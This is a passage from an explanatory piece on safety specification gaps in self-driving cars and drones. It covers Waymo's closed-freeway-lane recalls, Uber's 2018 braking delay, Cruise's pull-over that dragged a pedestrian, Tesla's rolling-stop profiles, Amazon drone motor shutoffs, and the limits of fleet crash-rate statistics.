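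Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says that the company counted eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, and reported no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall report as saying that a software update on November 6 was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On that account, three cars drove past cones three days after the update.

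The dates are not entirely clear. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates an entry by three Waymo cars near Burlingame to November 5. If this was the same event, it came before the update and is not evidence of whether the update worked. If there were two such events, the update failed within days.

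A Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder, as Rivers describes. The officers set this limit only by how they drove, without cones or signs, so a planner would have to infer that the open road ahead was off limits.

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways (see also CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. The DMV has given no date for lifting the restriction and first wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

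Waymo filed a second freeway recall on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles. By November 30 it had no final fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. That remedy is a hard constraint on where a car may drive. It covers every kind of freeway closure, including those the software cannot yet recognize, but it also rules out all freeway trips.

Waymo filed another recall the same day because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already installed a fix before it filed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports both recalls.

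Flooded roads exposed a similar gap earlier in the year. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, its software might detect a lane that could be too flooded to cross and then slow down without stopping. Slowing is sensible for a puddle, and stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, but past a certain depth, driving into the water more slowly doesn't make it safe, just as a small penalty on Zoey's motion sickness could not enforce her threshold. Here too, the first response was to limit where and when the cars could drive. NHTSA noted in its reply that Waymo added weather restrictions and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

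### Limits that delayed emergency braking

Uber's 2018 crash shows that a limit can cause harm even when designers add it for a good reason. On the night of March 18, an Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 final report describes the software's behavior in unusual detail.

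The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The planner could therefore avoid every predicted collision and still drive toward a person whose path had been predicted wrongly.

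About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had been concerned that false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason, so its designers had added a one-second delay in which the software would check the hazard and the safety driver could take over. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, the software would sound a warning and slow the car gradually.

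The limits were 7 m/s² for braking and 5 m/s³ for jerk. The table shows how they affect a car that is travelling at 19 m/s and recognizes the danger when it is 23 m, or about 1.2 seconds, from a person. The calculation is simplified and does not reconstruct the crash.

| Response | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Wait one second, then brake with jerk of up to 5 m/s³ | 18.9 m/s |
| Brake immediately with jerk of up to 5 m/s³ | 14.7 m/s |
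| Brake immediately with jerk of up to 20 m/s³ | 9.2 m/s |

All three responses end in a collision, but the impact energy in the last is less than a quarter of that in the first. The three are equally bad under a rule that counts only whether a collision happens, but not under the impact-energy rule in Censi and colleagues' rulebooks.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed its cars to brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision. It also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and kept Volvo's emergency braking system on during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These fixes changed the response to any imminent collision, not only to a person with a bicycle.

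The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because of a cell phone. It also criticized Uber's safety procedures and oversight of drivers. The specification and the driver's inattention made each other more dangerous, because the software delayed braking partly to give the driver time to act. It therefore relied on the driver most in the situations it handled worst.

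### A fallback that moved the car

In the Cruise case, the dangerous action came after the car had stopped. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had misidentified the crash as a side impact. The specified response to a side impact was to pull out of traffic. Pulling out is often sensible after a minor scrape, because a stationary car in a live lane can cause a second crash. But it is dangerous if someone is under the car, and the specification did not require the software to rule this out before moving.

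The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was, instead of pulling over, after a crash like this one. The change applied to certain collisions, so it was broader than a fix for one intersection but much narrower than a new fallback. A more general rule would keep the car still after any contact with a person, or any contact the software could not identify, until someone had checked. With that rule, the car would sometimes block traffic after hitting a traffic cone.

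Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver by then. At those rates, the probability of at least one such collision over that distance is between about 5 and 39 percent, so a company could drive millions of miles and find no sign of the fault. Engineers were more likely to find it by asking what could go wrong during each fallback maneuver, including what might be under or beside the car when it starts to move.

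California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The DMV said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and had not initially shown the agency the recording of the pull-over. Companies' reports are valuable evidence about specification gaps, but regulators also need access to the recordings.

### A driving style that allowed rolling stops

Tesla's 2022 recall involved behavior the company had deliberately allowed. Drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system they had to supervise, could choose a driving profile. Some profiles let the car go through an all-way stop without stopping completely.

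According to Tesla's report to NHTSA, the car could roll through the intersection at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) only if the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was adequate, and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

These conditions made the maneuver less dangerous than it may sound, since a car moving at 2.5 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² stops in about half a meter. But the main reason for stopping is to protect people the driver has not noticed. If the software missed a cyclist, the condition that no cyclist was present would appear to be met, and the car would roll forward. A complete stop gives the cyclist time to pass even then.

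Software that learned only from demonstrations might roll through stop signs because many people do. Tesla, however, had written explicit conditions for rolling stops, and the driver selected the profile that allowed them. The specification gap was therefore that a setting for driving style could loosen a traffic law. It would be safer if the setting changed only which legal trajectory the car chose.

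Tesla disabled the rolling-stop feature in 53,822 vehicles and said it knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. This removed the deliberate rolling stop but did not guarantee that the cars would always stop. In February 2023, the company recalled about 363,000 vehicles because cars running the same software could, among other faults, enter an intersection with a stop sign without fully stopping, or drive straight ahead from a turn-only lane.

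Tesla continued to offer driving profiles, and in October 2025 it introduced "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla about the new profile. That month the agency also opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles, after 58 reports of traffic violations with the driver-assistance software in use. Some cars ran red lights or drove in the wrong direction, and NHTSA counted 23 injuries.

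The investigation covers the driving software as a whole. NHTSA's opening summary does not attribute the violations to a particular profile, so the reports are not evidence that a faster style caused them. They do show why a style setting needs effective limits, because a profile that favors progress can make the car more likely to run a red light if the rule against it is not strictly enforced.

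### The thin record for robots and drones

Far less public information exists about specification gaps in robots than in cars. Workplace injury reports usually describe how a machine hurt someone but seldom list the limits its engineers had set. A robot's owner can also correct a setting without telling anyone, especially if no injury occurred. The shortage of published cases is therefore weak evidence that robots have fewer gaps than cars.

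In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell to the ground during test flights at a site in Oregon. According to NTSB records, the cause was faulty readings from the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The readings led the software to treat the drones as having landed and shut off their motors in the air.

This was partly a sensing failure, but the rule for shutting off the motors also mattered. Stopping the motors after landing protects people nearby, but it requires strong evidence that the drone is on the ground, because the same command in flight would make it crash. An earlier Amazon model had physical switches that could confirm contact with the ground. Software could also reject a landing signal if the drone had been high in the air a moment earlier. Amazon addressed the faulty readings with a software update before it resumed deliveries.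 A rule that requires two independent signs of landing would also protect against sensor faults that nobody has seen yet.

### What crash rates can and cannot settle

A list of failures doesn't show how dangerous a fleet is overall. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year.

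Waymo produced the figure and chose the comparison, so its method deserves scrutiny. Waymo also decides where and when its cars operate, so an analysis has to compare them with people driving on similar roads. For example, keeping the cars off flooded roads prevents crashes, but a fair benchmark should then leave out human crashes on those roads too. In a 2024 study with Waymo staff, the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. The study was not fully independent, but insurers have a financial reason to measure claims correctly.

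The reduction is large enough that modest errors in the comparison would not erase it. A passenger choosing between a Waymo ride and an average human driver on city streets can learn more from the overall crash rate than from the recalls.

The crash rate is less useful for judging particular gaps. The school-bus violations in Waymo's 2025 recall caused no collisions, so they did not raise the rate, however close a car came to a child. The 270 million miles also end before the October and November closures. Deaths are too rare to compare precisely over this distance. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so average driving would cause about three deaths over 270 million miles, and chance alone could easily produce one death or six.

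A fleet's errors can also cluster in a way that human errors usually do not. Seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on one day in May 2026, and five did so on one day in April. If seven unrelated drivers made that mistake on the same day, the signs would probably be at fault. The Waymo cars shared a specification, so an unusual closure that one car mishandled was likely to be mishandled by others. An average over millions of miles hides this pattern, and a gap that has done little harm so far could cause several crashes in one night.

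Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided to recall its cars. That comparison helps a company judge how urgent a problem is, but a faulty software release, unlike a single driver's violation, can change the behavior of an entire fleet within weeks.
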